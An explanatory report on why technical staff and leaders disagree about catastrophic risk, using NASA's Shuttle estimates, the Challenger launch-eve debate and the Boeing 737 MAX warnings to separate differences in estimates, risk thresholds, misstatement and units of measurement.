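# Why engineers and executives disagree about catastrophic risk inside the same organization

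## What kinds of disagreement about catastrophic risk are there?

Engineers and executives who work on the same dangerous technology often give very different odds of disaster. In the best-known example, Space Shuttle engineers put the chance of losing a vehicle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100, while NASA's management put it at 1 in 100,000. The physicist Richard Feynman reported both figures in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, which he wrote for the presidential commission that investigated the loss of Challenger in 1986. Staff and leaders at the companies that train the most capable AI models now argue over the odds of far larger disasters, with no past catastrophes on which to base an estimate.

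In this report, technical staff are the engineers, researchers and operators who work directly on a system. Leaders are the executives, senior managers and board members who can approve, delay or stop it. A risk estimate is a stated probability that a specific catastrophe will happen during a specified unit of activity or time, such as one flight or one decade.

A gap like NASA's can come from any of four situations:

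- The two groups hold different risk estimates.
- They share an estimate but would stop at different levels of risk.
- Leaders hold one estimate and state another.
- The two groups are talking about different events, or about different units of time or use.

### Why the record leaves room for disagreement

In Feynman's illustration, a risk of 1 in 100,000 per flight means that NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. Nuclear engineers use similar numbers. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), a guide for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), explains that an accident frequency of 1 in 10,000 per year implies an average wait of 10,000 years, but calls that wait a theoretical concept. Analysts use the frequency to calculate the chance of an accident over a period of interest.

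Nobody can check such a number by watching the system for a few years. If a system has run n times without a catastrophe and the true chance per run is p, the chance of that clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. This equals 5% when p is about 3/n, an upper limit that medical researchers know as the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples above 30 and warns that "zero events detected" does not show a treatment to be harmless.

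The Shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss before Challenger's last flight. At 95% confidence, that record puts an upper limit of about 12% on the risk per flight, far above both the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 and management's estimate of 1 in 100,000. If the true risk were 1 in 100, 24 flights in a row would succeed 79% of the time, compared with almost always if it were 1 in 100,000. The clean record therefore favored management's figure by a factor of less than 1.3, which is very weak evidence. To bring the upper limit down to 1 in 100,000 by flying alone, NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss.

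One way around the shortage is to use a longer record from similar systems. The set of past cases behind an estimate, such as all earlier solid-fuel rockets, is called a reference class, and choosing one is difficult. Siu and colleagues collected several estimates of how often a reactor core suffers serious damage, all published after the 2011 Fukushima accident. Cochran estimated 8 in 10,000 per reactor-year for all the world's power reactors, and 2 in 1,000 for boiling-water reactors with containments of the types in question at Fukushima. Gallucci estimated 1 in 10,000 for US reactors on inland sites. Some analysts counted Fukushima's three damaged cores as three accidents, while Kaiser counted them as one. The lowest and highest estimates differ by a factor of twenty, though all the analysts used much the same history.

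The philosopher Alan Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that this problem affects people who define probability as a frequency and also versions of the other main interpretations, including the one that treats probability as a degree of belief.

Analysts can instead calculate the chance of an accident from how often individual parts fail and the sequences linking those failures, a method called probabilistic risk assessment. For example, a reactor might lose its outside power supply once in 20 years on average and then depend on two backup generators, each of which fails to start one time in 100. If the two failures are independent, the yearly chance of losing all power is 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 5 in a million. But if one generator's failure raises the other's chance of failing to one in ten, because the same crew serviced both, the yearly chance is 5 in 100,000,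 ten times higher.

Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, emphasizes such dependencies and notes that where statistics are missing, the analyst must use other information, including expert judgment. Two competent engineers could disagree about that single one-in-ten figure and reach estimates that differ by a factor of ten.

For US reactors, the assessments that Siu and colleagues reviewed gave estimates from about 4 in a million to 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, mostly well below the rates based on counting past accidents. They prefer the assessments because a worldwide count treats all reactors as interchangeable, but they concede that analysts should re-examine their models when the two differ greatly. Most of the older studies that quantified their uncertainty gave a high estimate roughly ten or more times the low one, and those ranges typically left out uncertainty about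 the models themselves. With uncertainty this large, technical staff and leaders can read the same evidence in good faith and reach quite different estimates.

### Same estimate, different threshold

People who agree on the probability of a catastrophe can still disagree about whether to launch, because they may have different decision thresholds. A person's decision threshold is the probability of catastrophe above which they would not go ahead. Under the simplest rule, they go ahead if the probability times the loss is less than the benefit, so the threshold is the benefit divided by the loss.

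If a project's benefit is 1 and the possible loss is 1,000, in the same unit, going ahead is worthwhile only if the risk of that loss is below 0.1%. A leader who would enjoy the whole benefit but bear only a tenth of the loss stands to lose 100, which raises the leader's threshold to 1%. Suppose everyone agrees that the risk is 0.5%. The leader's expected loss is 0.005 × 100 = 0.5, half the benefit, so the leader goes ahead. Someone weighing the whole loss gets 0.005 × 1,000 = 5, five times the benefit, and stops. Better data would end this dispute only by moving the shared estimate below 0.1% or above 1%.

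The leader's share of the benefit matters as much as their share of the loss. A leader who bears a tenth of the loss and receives a tenth of the benefit is back at a threshold of 0.1%. The threshold changes when the two shares differ, and it can fall as well as rise. An engineer who would take the blame for an accident but gain little from a launch may have a lower threshold than the whole organization's stakes would justify.

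A rule based on expected loss is too crude for a risk-averse decision maker, who, as Paté-Cornell points out, gives extra weight to extreme outcomes. Two people with identical stakes can therefore have different thresholds for acceptable risk. Paté-Cornell recommends analyzing a risk independently of the decision maker's preferences and bringing those preferences in only at the decision. Ordinary speech combines the two. "It's safe enough to fly" contains both an estimate of the risk and a threshold for accepting it, so when a colleague disagrees, a listener cannot tell which of them the colleague disputes.

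People's willingness to take a risk can also change while their stated probability stays the same. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008), participants who were told about near misses, events that could have ended in disaster but did not, chose riskier options than those who were not told. The situation felt safer to them, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. A survey that collected only probability estimates could miss that change.

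### Holding one estimate and stating another

Feynman offered two explanations for management's figure. NASA's managers may have wanted to assure the government of the agency's perfection to protect its funding, or they may have sincerely believed the number, which Feynman thought would show an "almost incredible lack of communication" with their engineers.

The best evidence for separating these explanations concerns construction budgets. Flyvbjerg, Skamris Holm and Buhl's *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* examined 258 transport projects worth $90 billion and concluded that error could not explain the low cost estimates and that lying explained them best. Consistently low estimates alone would not prove lying, since sincere optimism also lowers estimates.

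*Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) treats honest error and deception as complementary explanations for inaccurate forecasts, though it acknowledges that the two are often hard to tell apart. Honest error is more likely where forecasters rarely get quick, clear feedback, and deception is more likely where they gain from a wrong figure. The paper's most useful comparison is between rail projects, which typically compete with one another for grants, and road projects, which typically draw on block funding. In a study of 234 projects, deliberate slanting was among the stated main causes of inaccurate traffic forecasts for 25% of the rail projects and none of the road projects. Road builders also get more practice at forecasting, so funding may not be the only reason for the difference, but practice alone would not explain why people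 reported slanting.

*Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) makes the general claim that bias is probably honest in small projects, but probably political, with some honest bias mixed in, in big projects that have strategic importance and close attention from top management. If this holds for accidents as well as budgets, a stated risk figure for a flagship project like the Shuttle is especially suspect. But it may not hold, because a cost forecast can be checked against the actual cost within some years, and hundreds of finished projects reveal a pattern. A stated risk of 1 in 100,000 may go decades without any event that could show it to be wrong.

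The construction research suggests that leaders can slant figures themselves as well as receive slanted ones from below. Flyvbjerg and colleagues observe that in every pair of levels in an organization, one party acts on behalf of the other. The head of an agency supervises engineers but also asks a legislature for money, and can have a motive to distort the risk when making that request.

### Different events and different units

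Some apparent disagreements disappear once both sides state the risk over the same number of flights, plants or years. An engineer who expects to lose a vehicle at some point in a program of 100 flights and a manager who puts the risk at 1% per flight hold the same estimate, because a 1% risk per flight gives a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of at least one loss in 100 flights. Siu and colleagues do a similar calculation for reactors. A core-damage frequency of 5 in 100,000 per plant per year, across a US fleet of roughly 100 plants, gives a 0.5% chance per year of an accident somewhere in the country and a 5% chance over ten years, provided the plants stay as they are. A plant manager could therefore put the risk at 1 in 20,000 for one plant in one year, and a national official could put it at 1 in 20 for the whole fleet over ten years, without disagreeing.

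The choice of event can matter even more. The Three Mile Island accident of 1979 wrecked a reactor core but released about a two-millionth as much radioactive iodine as Chernobyl, by the estimates in Siu and colleagues' guide. An engineer estimating the chance of core damage and an executive estimating the chance of harm to the public should therefore give different numbers. Each Shuttle carried two solid rockets, so anyone starting from the failure rate of one rocket had to double it. Feynman attributes the figure of 1 in 100,000 to management both for loss of the vehicle and for failure of the main engines alone, so it is hard to know which event the managers had in mind.

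### Telling them apart

The two groups should first agree on which catastrophe they are estimating and over what unit, such as one launch or one year, because these differences are the easiest to settle. Each group can then privately write down a probability for that catastrophe over that unit. If their probabilities and recommendations now agree, they had disagreed only because they were using different definitions.

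If the numbers still differ, the next step is to ask for the reference class or accident sequence behind each one. Honest differences can usually be traced to something people can examine together, such as whether two generators really fail independently. More testing helps resolve them, as does comparison with similar past cases. Flyvbjerg and colleagues describe how the UK Department for Transport built such a comparison into its budgeting. The funder chose what chance of an overrun to accept, and the department used past overruns to recommend how much to add to a road budget. It recommended adding 15% if the funder would accept a 50% chance of an overrun, and 32% if the funder would accept only a 20% chance.

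When people privately estimate the same risk but recommend different actions, it is useful to ask what probability of disaster would make each of them stop. If their answers differ, the remedy is to change who decides or who bears the loss. For infrastructure, Flyvbjerg and colleagues want the bodies that propose and approve a project to share the cost of overruns, and private financiers to put up at least a third of the capital at their own risk. The loss of a crew cannot be shared this way, so for accidents it is probably more practical for someone outside the project to set the maximum acceptable probability in advance. Paté-Cornell cites a US Environmental Protection Agency goal of this kind, which is to keep each person's cancer risk from pollutants below one in a million.

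Misstatement is harder to detect, since a leader who misleads a funder may also answer a questionnaire dishonestly. Evidence of it includes an internal calculation that does not match the public figure, a number that changes with the audience, or a number that nobody can derive. More data will not correct it. Flyvbjerg (2003) made this point in *Delusions of Success*, replying to two researchers who had blamed rosy business forecasts on optimism. He argued that both the causes and the remedies are different where organizational pressure is strong. Flyvbjerg and colleagues propose remedies that include independent review, public hearings and, for the most egregious forecasts, criminal penalties.

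A single disagreement can have more than one of these sources, and one source can contribute to another. Flyvbjerg and colleagues note that if the person who approves a project is more cautious than the person who proposes it, the proposer has a reason to play down the risk. A difference in thresholds can then lead the proposer to give the approver a false estimate.

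## How far apart were the Space Shuttle estimates, and who was right?

NASA's managers and engineers differed by a factor of a thousand on the risk of losing a Shuttle. The two famous figures come from Feynman's investigation, not a survey. He read NASA's documents, interviewed managers and engineers at the Marshall Space Flight Center, which oversaw the Shuttle's engines and boosters, and talked informally with engineers elsewhere. He does not say how many people he asked, how he chose them or how he worded the question. He thought the chance of failure was "of the order of a percent", close to the working engineers' estimate, but difficult to state more accurately.

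### The numbers behind the famous pair

The best-documented figure came from Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, who counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman considered 1 in 50 more reasonable for mature rockets, because the count included the first flights of new designs. He thought careful selection and inspection of parts might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but that 1 in 1,000 was probably not achievable with the technology of the time.

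This count suggests that the engineers' estimate was too optimistic as well. Every Shuttle had two boosters, so a failure rate of 1 in 100 per booster means a risk of about 1 in 50 per flight, not counting the engines, the heat shield or the landing. An engineer who put the risk for the whole vehicle at 1 in 100 was therefore assuming a failure rate of 1 in 200 or lower for each booster.

Feynman roughly calculated the risk from the three liquid-fuel main engines. The engines had run for about 250,000 seconds in tests and flights and had failed seriously perhaps 16 times, with 13 of those failures in the first half of that time. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more surprise. A mission uses each engine for about 500 seconds, so one surprise in 250,000 seconds is 1 in 500 per engine per mission. Three engines would triple the figure, but the Shuttle could survive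 some engine failures, so he settled on a mission risk of no less than 1 in 500 from unknown faults alone, before adding the risk from known but unsolved problems.

He then reported four other estimates of the chance that the main engines would cause a mission to fail:

| Who gave the estimate | Chance per mission |
|---|---|
| Independent engineer consulting for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at Marshall | 1 in 300 |
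| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which built the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

The Rocketdyne engineers' estimate of the risk was about 33 times lower than that of the NASA engineers who oversaw their work, and at least a hundred times lower than the independent consultant's. These disagreements were all between engineers. Feynman does not explain how any of the four groups reached its number. Rocketdyne's engineers knew the engine best and also worked for the company that sold it, and either fact could explain their confidence.

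The Shuttle flew 135 times, and neither of its two losses began with the engines. That record does not settle who was right about the engines. It would be almost certain if Rocketdyne's estimate were correct, and would still have a 64% chance if Marshall's were. The consultant's upper estimate of 2 in 100 looks too high, because it would give such a record only a 7% chance.

Part of the difficulty was deciding what counted as a failure. Inspectors had found cracks in turbine blades in the engines' high-pressure fuel pumps. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) treats a cracked blade as a failure, and NASA had originally borrowed the FAA's rule that sample engines must run without failure for twice the time being certified. But NASA eventually certified the blades for 1,375 seconds, a running time at which inspectors had already found cracks. Officials defended this by counting only a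 completely broken blade as a failure, and Feynman noted that no engine had yet failed by that definition.

### Where 1 in 100,000 came from

Management defended its confidence in a February 1985 document from the Johnson Space Center on the safety of launching plutonium-powered space probes. It argued that because the Shuttle carried people, "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0." Feynman could not tell whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. Management added that crewed programs had historically relied on engineering judgment instead of numerical probabilities. Feynman answered that NASA was appealing to history but would not count failures the way Ullian had. He also asked why, if engineering judgment was the standard, the engineers' judgment differed so much from management's.

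NASA had a reason to distrust such calculations. During the Apollo program, an analysis put the chance of success below 5%. Jones reports in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* that NASA's administrator feared the numbers "could do irreparable harm" and ended the work. Apollo then succeeded, which made the method look unreliable. In *Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle*, Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001) trace the error to analysts who used cautious values for each part instead of average ones. The effect of this caution compounds across parts. If a mission needs ten parts that each work 99% of the time, it succeeds about 90% of the time, but an analyst who cautiously enters 90% for each part gets 35%.

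The Shuttle program still had to produce some numbers, because it planned to launch the Galileo probe with plutonium on board. Jones describes three studies:

- The first found that the solid boosters were the greatest danger and that such rockets had failed in about 1 launch in 40. NASA set that record aside and replaced it with an "engineering judgment" that put the risk at 1 in 1,000, or as low as 1 in 10,000.
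- The Air Force criticized that study for disregarding the data it had gathered and for "arbitrary assignment of risk levels apparently per sponsor direction". It thought the boosters' track record suggested a rate of around 1 in 100.
- The Johnson Space Center did its own analysis and gave a booster failure a probability of 1 in 100,000.

Paté-Cornell and Dillon give a similar account of the early studies, which had small budgets and tight limits on their scope and data. NASA required the analysts to treat its experts' opinions as data. One of these opinions, which no formal analysis supported, put the chance of a booster failure at 1 in 100,000. Using inputs like these, the studies estimated the risk of losing the vehicle and crew at about one in several thousand flights.

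Even the studies that accepted NASA's preferred inputs contradicted management's figure for the whole vehicle. Managers gave a risk of 1 in 100,000 for both the vehicle and the main engines, and NASA's experts gave the same figure for the boosters. These figures cannot all be right, because the risk to the vehicle includes the risks from the engines and the boosters. Paté-Cornell and Dillon recall that people at NASA often casually quoted probabilities of 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million, for single systems and for entire missions, to express confidence. Management's number is probably best read as a way of saying "very safe" rather than as a calculated estimate.

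Jones goes further and calls the decision to abandon risk analysis after Apollo the fundamental cause of the Challenger disaster, since it let designers leave out a crew escape system without knowing how dangerous the Shuttle was. But his own evidence weakens this claim, because analysts found a high failure rate for the boosters before Challenger, and NASA replaced their number. More analysis would have helped only if someone had been required to use the results.

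### The night before the launch

The debate before Challenger's last flight was about whether the booster joints would seal in the cold, a narrower question than the overall odds of failure. Each booster was a stack of steel segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint against the hot gas inside. Cold stiffens rubber, and a stiff ring may seal too slowly. In the coldest previous launch, in January 1985, the rings were at 53°F. Afterward, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the Utah company that made the boosters, found jet-black grease between the rings, a sign that gas had passed the first one.

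The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reconstructed the events of January 27, 1986, mostly from testimony, in *The Contributing Cause of The Accident*. High winds had canceled that day's launch, and forecasters expected a night near 20°F. Early in the afternoon, a manager at Marshall asked Thiokol whether the cold was a concern. The company's engineers met in Utah and agreed that the launch temperature would be far below any for which they had data. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site in Florida, wanted an engineering decision, "not a program management decision," so he told a manager in Utah to make sure that Robert Lund, the company's vice president of engineering, was involved.

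In a first call at 5:45 p.m., Thiokol said it thought NASA should delay. Judson Lovingood, a manager at Marshall, heard a recommendation to delay and suggested warning Arnold Aldrich, who managed the whole Shuttle program from Houston. Lovingood's superior, Stanley Reinartz, heard only questions that needed looking into and chose not to tell Aldrich.

The main call began at 8:45 p.m. and connected Utah, Alabama and Florida. Roger Boisjoly, Thiokol's O-ring specialist, explained that sealing a joint with a cold ring was like pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. Someone pointed out that gas had also leaked past a ring on a flight launched at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the leak on the cold flight had been much worse, but he could not quantify his concern when asked. Lund then presented the engineers' recommendation not to launch with the rings below 53°F.

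NASA's managers objected strongly. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation, but added that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project, argued that the data did not change the existing case for flying. He also complained that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that the rule might ground the Shuttle until April. Mulloy later could not remember exactly when he made the April remark, and believed that only the people with him in Florida had heard it.

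Joe Kilminster, Thiokol's vice president for boosters, said he could not recommend a launch, then asked for five minutes off the line, which became a private discussion of about half an hour. Around ten engineers and four vice presidents were in the room. Boisjoly used photographs of the soot to argue against launching, and his colleague Arnold Thompson used a sketch of the joint, until both concluded that nobody was listening. By Boisjoly's account, no engineer spoke in favor of the launch. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager present, said they had to make a management decision and told Lund "to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". The four vice presidents then decided among themselves.

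At about 11 p.m. Kilminster came back on the line and said that the cold was a concern but the data were inconclusive, and he recommended launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. In Florida, McDonald kept arguing after the call ended, citing the ice on the launch pad and the rough seas facing the booster recovery ships. He said he would not want to explain to a board of inquiry why he had let the Shuttle fly outside the conditions the boosters were qualified for.

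Around 11:30 p.m. Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich. They discussed the recovery ships and did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy later testified that the seals were an issue for his level of management to resolve, and that it had done so. At 5 a.m. the two men told William Lucas, Marshall's director, that Thiokol had raised a concern about the cold but everyone had since agreed to go ahead. Lucas was outside the formal chain of launch decisions and did not pass this on.

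The Shuttle broke up 73 seconds after liftoff the next morning, and all seven people aboard died. The launch director, the director of the Kennedy Space Center, Aldrich and NASA's head of space flight, Jesse Moore, all told the Commission that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. During the flight's readiness reviews, Moore, Aldrich and the launch director also did not know that Marshall had placed a formal launch restriction on the boosters after serious O-ring damage in 1985, or that Mulloy had waived it for six flights in a row. The Commission thought it highly unlikely that the top officials would have gone ahead had they known all the facts. The launch director testified that he would not have launched below 53°F had he known what the engineers knew, although people asked about this after a disaster have every reason to give that answer.

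None of the recollections the Commission quoted includes a numerical probability of failure. The people on the call disagreed about whether cold made the seals more dangerous and about who had to prove what. Lund testified that Thiokol normally had to show that its boosters were ready to fly, but on this night "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". He could not prove it, so he changed his recommendation.

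Nobody could have met that standard. During the hearings, Feynman pointed out to Boisjoly that five of the joints had held even on the fatal flight, so a proof that all of them would fail would have been wrong. A launch with a one-in-ten chance of destroying the vehicle is intolerably dangerous, but an engineer who has to prove that it will fail will always lose the argument. Shifting the burden of proof worked like requiring a much higher probability of failure before postponing the launch, which nobody on the call had openly proposed.

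### What the temperature record could have shown

The engineers had better evidence than they presented. *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the Marshall center, sorts the 24 earlier flights by temperature in its chapter "The Challenger Accident". Of the 20 launched at 66°F or above, three had damage to the O-rings in the joints between segments. All four launched below 63°F had such damage. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of the four coldest flights all being among the seven with O-ring damage would have been about 1 in 300 (7/24 × 6/23 × 5/22 × 4/21).

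That is strong evidence that cold made damage more likely. The engineers had blamed temperature before the launch, so this was not just a pattern found by searching after the accident. But nobody at Thiokol or NASA drew a simple graph of damage against temperature. The call came to focus on two flights with leaks, one cold and one warm, which seemed to cancel each other out as evidence. The participants also grouped together different kinds of joints, some sensitive to temperature and others to the pressure that technicians used to test the seals.

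*Power to Explore* goes a little too far in concluding that the engineers would have known from this comparison that the launch was very risky. All seven damaged flights landed safely, so the counts show how often cold rings suffered damage, not how often they would fail completely. The forecast of 29°F was also 24 degrees below the coldest launch on record, and no one could say with any precision what would happen at that temperature. But the comparison would have answered Mulloy's main objection, that damage had occurred at all temperatures, by showing that it occurred on three of 20 warm flights and all four cold ones.

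### Marshall's side of the story

The Commission concluded that Thiokol's management reversed itself "at the urging of Marshall" and against its engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer. It also criticized Marshall for trying to resolve serious problems internally without reporting them upward. Power to Explore calls this account oversimplified and says that the Commission dismissed the testimony of Marshall's people. It says that Marshall's managers had studied the joints for years and sincerely believed them safe, so they had no bad news to hide.

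Several facts support that reading. Marshall and Thiokol had briefed NASA headquarters on the O-ring damage in August 1985, and the Commission judged that briefing detailed enough to require a fix before the next flight. On the night of the call, Marshall's managers did not know that senior Thiokol executives were in the room in Utah, or that those executives had overruled their engineers. Hardy had said he would not launch over Thiokol's objection, and nobody at Thiokol spoke up when Reinartz invited dissent. The history also describes a commercial pressure that the Commission overlooked. A month before the launch, NASA had announced rules for bringing in a second supplier of boosters, which threatened Thiokol's monopoly as its contract was coming up for renewal.

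The same history also supports the Commission's complaint that information was not passed on, which is compatible with sincere belief at the top of Marshall. The August briefing left out the effect of cold on the rings, and Marshall had apparently told Thiokol to delete a sentence about it. At least two Marshall engineers also opposed the launch. One of them, Ben Powers, told his superior that he supported the contractor "100 percent", but the objection never reached Hardy, and Powers did not think it was his place to go over his superior's head.

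Engineers also disagreed with each other, not only with managers. In the late 1970s, two Marshall engineers, Leon Ray and John Miller, called the joint design "completely unacceptable" after tests showed that the joint opened under pressure. Thiokol's engineers defended the design, and Marshall's managers sided with Thiokol, which had more experience with solid rockets. Similarly, the company that built the main engines was more confident in them than NASA's own engineers were. As late as August 1985, Thiokol and Marshall told headquarters that it was safe to keep flying while they worked on a new joint design.

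The participants also disagreed about the ethics of that night. In *Ethical Decisions*, Boisjoly called Thiokol's private discussion an "unethical decision-making forum", but he had told the Commission that he would never take away management's right to hear an engineer and then decide. The two positions are consistent if he objected to how the managers decided, since they stopped consulting the engineers before they wrote up the reasons for launching.

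### Scoring the estimates

In 2011, as the shuttle program was ending, NASA's safety office in Houston used three decades of flight experience to estimate the risk at each stage of the program. *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011) quotes the newspaper Florida Today's report of the results. The estimated chance of catastrophe was 1 in 9 on each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 on each of the next 16, which included Challenger's last. By 2011 it had fallen to 1 in 90. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) gives a slightly lower figure for the first flight, 1 in 12, from the same line of work.

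Benjamin and colleagues also show two early predictions for the whole vehicle, one each by the analysts Wiggins and Weatherwax. The table compares these and the other estimates with the retrospective figure of 1 in 10.

| Estimate of losing the vehicle and crew | Risk per flight | How many times too low |
|---|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Wiggins | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 100 to 1,000 |
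| Working engineers | about 1 in 100 | 10 |
| Weatherwax | 1 in 35 | 3.5 |

By this measure, the engineers were far closer than management but still much too optimistic. The measure depends on hindsight, though, because NASA's analysts built their model after both accidents and included what they had learned from them. John Shannon, who managed the Shuttle program in 2011, told Florida Today that "there was no way to know at the time."

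To measure the effect of hindsight, Benjamin and colleagues removed the lessons of the two accidents from the model. They found that the actual risk just before Challenger's last flight was about five times what a detailed assessment would have shown at the time. If the actual risk was 1 in 10, such an assessment would have given about 1 in 50. So Shannon is partly right that most of the engineers' error came from dangers nobody had fully appreciated. But this explains little of the error in management's figure, which was 2,000 times lower than what a detailed assessment could have found. Paté-Cornell and Dillon add that a later analysis by Kaplan, which used only the Shuttle's near misses before Challenger, also pointed to a much higher risk than NASA's early studies had.

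The flight record is a check on the estimates that does not depend on any model. NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. If the risk had been 1 in 100 throughout, the chance of two or more losses would have been 39%. If it had been 1 in 100,000, as management estimated, the chance would have been less than one in a million, so bad luck cannot plausibly explain the losses.

The record is much less useful for judging the engineers. The chance of exactly one loss in the first 25 flights was about 20% if the risk was 1 in 100, and about 19% if the retrospective figures are right, so the outcome fits both equally well. The case that the engineers were too optimistic about the early flights therefore rests on the reconstruction and on older evidence that also suggested a higher risk, such as Ullian's count of booster failures.

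After Challenger, NASA's leaders adopted numbers much closer to the engineers'. The New York Times (2005) reported that officials put the risk at 1 in 50 when flights resumed in 1988. The official figure then improved to 1 in 145, 1 in 161 and, in 1998, 1 in 254, before new assessments early in the next decade raised the estimated risk to 1 in 123. Some of the improvement was real, as Benjamin and colleagues estimate that the redesign after Challenger cut the total risk by about 40%. But that would reduce a risk of 1 in 10 only to about 1 in 17. In *A Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems*, Williams, Ross and Nieberding observe that formal assessments made after the accident still put the risk many times lower than the retrospective figures did. They attribute much of this optimism to the assessments' neglect of human error.

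*Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) found that the risk barely improved over the first 25 flights and fell substantially only after major events such as the two accidents, which showed NASA where the main dangers were. The risk could also rise without anyone noticing. In late 1998, the year of the official 1 in 254 estimate, NASA changed how it applied the foam insulation on the Shuttle's fuel tank. According to Benjamin and colleagues, the change unexpectedly caused more debris to strike the vehicle and raised the total risk by about 80%. A piece of that insulation broke open Columbia's wing in 2003.

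## Does the same gap appear in other organizations, or only in hindsight?

Staff also gave warnings before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the Fukushima nuclear accident and the loss of the Titan submersible. None of the investigations found a pair of estimates as clear as NASA's 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000. Usually one side had a calculation, a test result or a written objection, and the other had stated no estimate. Because the investigations began after the disasters, they are poor evidence of how often such warnings are right.

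### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered flight-control software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down. The fullest account of the warnings is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, and it is openly critical of both Boeing and the FAA.

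The earliest warning came in a 2012 simulator test, when a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to a mistaken MCAS activation and described the result as "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. Boeing recorded the result in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. At least four Boeing employees authorized to act for the FAA knew about it, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.

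The test result apparently did not reach the top of the program either. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, approved a redesign in March 2016 that gave MCAS more power to move the plane's tail at low speed. He told the committee he had not known about the simulator test, or that MCAS relied on one sensor and could activate repeatedly. He said he relied on the program's engineers, none of whom formally reported to him.

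Those engineers had discussed both weaknesses. In 2015, one of the FAA-authorized employees asked whether the failure of a single sensor could affect MCAS. In June 2016, after a test flight in which MCAS worked against the pilot, an authorized employee raised the danger of faulty sensor readings, but colleagues, particularly the test pilots, discounted it. Another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague thought it wasn't, although the pilot "could fight the MCAS input" and end up with the plane badly out of balance. These were disagreements among technical staff, like the earlier ones over the Shuttle's booster joints.

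Boeing's managers did overrule staff on other matters. In 2013 they rejected an engineer's request for a backup speed indicator because of its cost and because it might have required simulator training for pilots. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per plane if the FAA required that training. The discount could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

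In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor at the 737 factory, warned the program's general manager that production pressure was causing safety problems, and wrote that he was hesitant to put his family on a Boeing airplane. Pierson says that when they met, he told the manager the military would halt production over such problems, and the manager replied that the military was "not a profit-making organization". Boeing continued to increase production.

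### The FAA's forecast of more crashes

The clearest risk estimate came from the FAA, five weeks after the first crash. On December 3, 2018, its staff projected that if Boeing did not fix MCAS, the fleet would have more than 15 further fatal crashes over its 30-year life, killing over 2,900 people. The projection took into account an emergency directive that the FAA had sent to pilots. It also assumed that 99 pilots in 100 would respond correctly. The committee's staff thought this assumption was far too optimistic, given the result of Boeing's own test.

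A review board at the FAA's Seattle office saw the projection on December 11. In February 2019, Ali Bahrami, the agency's head of aviation safety, and other officials described the first crash to two members of Congress as a "one-off". A year after the board saw the projection, Bahrami said he was not familiar with its details. The FAA would not tell the committee which senior leaders knew of it.

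The FAA let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, which it expected by July 2019. According to Roll Call's *FAA review predicted fatalities after first Boeing 737 Max crash* (2019), the agency later said it had used the analysis to validate its directive to pilots. Peter DeFazio, the committee's chairman, said the FAA had "rolled the dice" with the public's safety.

The projected risk looks much smaller over a shorter period. Fifteen crashes among 4,800 planes over 30 years is one crash per 9,600 plane-years (4,800 × 30 ÷ 15). Boeing had delivered 387 planes by March 2019. A fleet of that size would fly about 226 plane-years in the seven months between the projection and the expected fix, so the chance of another crash in that time would be about 2%. The same projection could therefore mean a crash every two years for three decades to an analyst and a 98% chance of reaching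 July safely to an official. This conversion is rough because the fleet was growing. Even so, a 2% chance of killing almost 200 people is a serious risk.

The second crash came three months after the projection. By the same calculation, the chance of a crash that soon was only about 1%, so the projection was probably too low.

After that crash, engineers in the Seattle office recommended grounding the plane while investigators looked for the cause. One engineer made a preliminary estimate that the risk of another crash was more than 13 times what FAA guidelines allowed, according to The Independent's report on a later review by the Transportation Department's inspector general. An FAA official described this as a 25% chance of an accident within 60 days. The Week's *FAA overruled engineers to let Boeing 737 Max keep flying* adds that the estimate never went through managerial review, because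 detailed flight data were lacking.

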